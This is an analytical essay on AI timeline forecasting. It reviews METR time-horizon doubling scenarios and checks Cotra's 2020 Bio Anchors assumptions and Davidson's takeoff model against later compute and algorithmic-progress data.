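If several trends fit the record, a forecaster should give the date under each one and the probability of each trend. The forecast should also state the starting level, the success rate, the kind of task and the years each doubling time is based on, because changing any of these can move the date. The table below starts from the 40-hour horizon of September 2026 and shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month and a working year of about 2,000 hours.

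| Assumed trend | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days, constant | 6 months | 17 months |
| 131 days, each doubling 10% shorter | 8 months | 19 months |
| 131 days, constant | 9 months | 24 months |
| 131 days, each doubling 10% longer | 9 months | 31 months |
| 207 days, constant | 14 months | 38 months |

Drift in the doubling time hardly affects the forecast for a working month, which is only two doublings away, but it shifts the forecast for a working year, which is 5.6 doublings away, by almost a year. Someone planning for 2027 can mostly ignore possible acceleration, but for 2030 they need to estimate its probability.

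The probabilities should change as new models come out, though probably not after a single one. By March 2027, the three constant rates give horizons of about 165, 105 and 75 hours, which are too close to tell apart if measurements can be wrong by a factor of two. By September 2027, they give about 690, 280 and 140 hours. One good measurement could then rule out either the fastest or the slowest rate, if METR's suite has enough tasks of that length.

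## Checking the 2020 forecast against later data

Six years after Cotra's 2020 report, its assumed rates of change for spending and hardware prices have been fairly accurate. But the report assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, and they have improved about threefold a year. That error explains most of the gap between its forecast date, in the 2050s, and the much earlier dates that many forecasters now give.

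Two reviews make the comparison. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's recent measurements into a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied Crox's criticisms to Cotra's own model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

### Expected and measured growth

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the same rate they had expected for effective compute, and algorithms contributed a further threefold gain. If the expected growth included a 1.3-fold yearly gain from algorithms, the forecast for physical compute was about 2.8-fold a year.

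Alexander puts the total gap at about 12 orders of magnitude. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the requirement would be 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap at a constant rate.

| Growth rates | Physical compute | Algorithms | Years to gain 12 OOM | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 | 2042 |
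| Physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate moves the forecast more than eight years earlier, compared with fewer than four for correcting physical compute. Alexander concludes that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's.

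That is true of this simple division but not of Cotra's spreadsheet, which also caps how far the requirement can fall. The cap for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 OOM, and a requirement that falls threefold a year reaches it in just over six years. The other 9 OOM have to come from growth in physical compute, which takes 20 years at 2.8-fold a year. Correcting the rate but keeping the cap therefore brings the date forward by little more than a year.

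Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress were probably too low as well. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithms had gained almost 2.9 orders of magnitude by 2026, while Cotra allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors only 2 for the rest of the century. Her caps could still be right if progress in language models carries over poorly to transformative AI, but a forecaster who updates the rate of progress should also reconsider the caps.

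The constant 3.6-fold rate is also a simplification. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every six months until 2025 and much more slowly after that. With her inputs, effective compute grows nearly sevenfold a year up to 2025 and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. It gains 12 orders of magnitude by about 2047, rather than by 2042 as the constant rate implies.

The assumed growth rate affects how accurate her forecast of physical compute looks. For 2025 she expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute had grown from GPT-3's level by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models, the largest run in 2025 would have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it had grown 3.6-fold a year, that run would have used only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Her forecast for 2025 was almost exact if the first rate is right, and too high if the second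 is.

Some of that accuracy came from errors that offset each other. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, less than half the $1 billion Cotra expected. But an H100 running at half its peak speed delivers about six times the FLOP per dollar she had assumed for 2025.

Neither model included the length of training runs. A developer who trains for six months instead of three gets twice the computation from the same chips. Longer runs raised physical compute for a while, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because the chips and methods go out of date during a very long run.

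### Where the algorithmic rate came from

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020).

Hernandez and Brown trained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the whole period, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

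Other evidence seemed to fit. Hernandez and Brown also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed on the same hardware every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Christiano told Cotra that an earlier study of six fields by Grace (2013) suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed a slower rate, with the requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so progress would have to come from methods developed for other tasks. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

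Threefold annual growth is 0.48 orders of magnitude per year, compared with 0.23 for Hernandez and Brown's rate and 0.11 for Cotra's. About two-thirds of Cotra's shortfall was already in Hernandez and Brown's rate, which she started from, and her adjustment added the other third.

She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to prefer the opposite adjustment. Dividing 16 months by Hadshar's estimated factor of 1.7, instead of multiplying by it, would have given a halving time of about 9 months, or 2.4-fold progress a year. The 12 OOM would then have taken 14 to 15 years, six or seven fewer than with the slower rate.

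### Progress at the frontier

Hernandez and Brown measured the falling amount of computation needed to match AlexNet, an easy target by modern standards. Their measure therefore reflects how well new methods work in small training runs. A frontier measure tracks how much less computation it takes to match a recent leading model, which involves far larger runs. Alexander says later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

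One likely reason is that many improvements work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm worth a 2-fold increase in computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 1,000-fold increase at about 10²⁵. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a real example that partly fits this pattern, because it does better than older designs in large training runs but worse in small ones.

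Forethought discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which argues that a handful of scale-dependent algorithms produced most of the apparent progress in training language models. Among the smaller improvements, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows a factor of about 3 for designs that run only part of the network for each word, less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes, and roughly 2 for tricks that the 2025 paper left out. Multiplied together, these give at most a ninefold gain, or two years of progress at threefold a year. Most of the gain since the transformer appeared in 2017 would have to come from elsewhere, such as scale-dependent methods, longer inputs or better training data.

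Scale-dependent algorithms cause a problem for models that multiply separate trends. Suppose the gain in Forethought's example rises along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each extra OOM of physical compute then brings another 0.27 OOM of algorithmic gain, even without new ideas. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, this one algorithm would add 0.15 OOM a year, more than Cotra's assumed rate for all algorithmic progress. The gain would also stop growing if physical compute stopped growing.

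Current estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses Erdil and Besiroglu's (2022) estimate for image models of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. That is well above Hernandez and Brown's rate for the same field, so the choice of image recognition can't fully explain Cotra's low figure.

The threefold estimate is for language models. Epoch AI acknowledges that it rests on limited data, mixes results from different tests, and can't separate better algorithms from better training data. In December 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

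The table shows what each estimate implies for the 12 OOM gap if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to gain 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI (assumed) | 1.3× | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 1.7× | 15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models | 2.5× | 13 |
| Epoch AI | Language models | 3× | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | Frontier models | 6× | 9 |
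| Ho and colleagues, range | Frontier models | 1–50× | 5–22 |

The dates in the last row span a wider range than all the hardware halving times compared earlier would produce at these growth rates. A forecaster with limited time should now spend it on the algorithmic rate, the input Cotra gave the least attention.

### Davidson's model and the 2030 date

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers, and says this matches the current mood. But faster growth accounts for only part of the change in the date.

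In a report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that increase takes just under four years. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate Crox gives for Davidson's original settings, it takes about ten.

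In the model, AI systems also do some of the research before they can do all of it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that including this work makes the forecast earlier. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Crox made two changes to the model, whose original settings put full automation of the economy in about 2040:

| Change | Date of full automation |
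|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement comes from Crox's estimate that systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He combined this with Davidson's figure of 6 OOM between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, which cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. His headline date of about 2030 is an average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035, most of which assume that growth slows as training gets more expensive.

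Measured growth alone brings the date forward by about five years. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox called the more debatable of his two changes. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Epoch AI's growth data can't confirm the figure, so the 2030 date is partly a new guess about the requirement.

### Forecasts and revisions from 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. In the same update, she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold. Hadshar quotes corrections of a factor of two to three for the newer chip, two to three for big companies' discounts, and about 1.5 for better utilisation. Together they multiply to a factor between 6 and 14.

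At the growth rates in Cotra's model, however, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by only about two and a half years, or three and a half once spending has reached its limit. Better hardware figures therefore explain at most about a third of her ten-year revision. She attributed most of the changes to further thought and discussion rather than to events in the world, and they did not include a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander credits Hobbhahn, who wrote at around the time of her revision, with correctly expecting faster algorithms, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra had in 2020.

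The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2022, and their near-term figures were less accurate than Cotra's older ones. By 2023, Hadshar could already show that their price and spending forecasts for 2024 were inaccurate. She found this striking because the superforecasters had made their forecasts later than Cotra and for an earlier date.

The price error came partly from outdated data. According to one summary of a team's discussion, five of the eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and many had relied on a Wikipedia article that left out Nvidia's dedicated AI chips.

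The spending error came from reasonable arguments that turned out to be wrong. Forecasters pointed to several years of flat training costs, and they also expected a shortage of text to keep models small or cost-cutting at Meta and Google to reduce budgets. The tournament closed at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their most aggressive forecast was $70 million. GPT-4.5, released soon after that date, cost about 11 times the median forecast and 6 times the most aggressive one.

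The tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress used the same AlexNet measure that had misled Cotra. The superforecasters' answers implied progress of about 1.5-fold a year, half the rate for language models. One team noticed that nobody had submitted new results to OpenAI's public list for this benchmark, perhaps because researchers had lost interest in it. Results on a neglected benchmark can stay flat even while methods at the frontier improve quickly.

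### The untested requirement

These comparisons test the inputs to the forecasts, not the arrival date. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, and nobody knows how much computation it needs.

If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it reached about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. Under Cotra's inputs, it would reach that level in about 2030, and her model gave an 8% probability of transformative AI by then. 10²⁹ FLOP is above her median requirement for the lifetime anchor (10²⁸ FLOP) but almost two orders of magnitude below her median for the short-horizon anchor (10³¹ FLOP). On this estimate, developers have tested only the low end of her distribution of compute requirements.

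Alexander's argument that METR's time horizons have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". METR's is the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's is how long it takes during training to see the effect of a change to the network. Language models are, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon anchor, because they now complete tasks many hours long even though developers train them largely to predict the next word, which has a very short effective horizon.

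The requirement may also have been poorly defined from the start. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient 2020 algorithms were than the brain. *Open Thread 422* highlights an objection from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, who says she based her answer of about 2.5 OOM on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, moving the estimate's starting year by ten years changes the requirement by 4.8 OOM.

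Because the requirement is so loosely constrained, the same model can produce very different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. His date has held up better than hers so far, but that doesn't show that the model's structure is right.

Alexander says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the difference comes from the survey's strict definition, which required AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

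A forecaster can also accept all the measured growth rates and still forecast 2050. Suppose effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and then slows to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, about the pace in Cotra's model once spending reaches its limit. By 2050 it would reach about 10³⁸ FLOP, which is her median for the long-horizon anchor.
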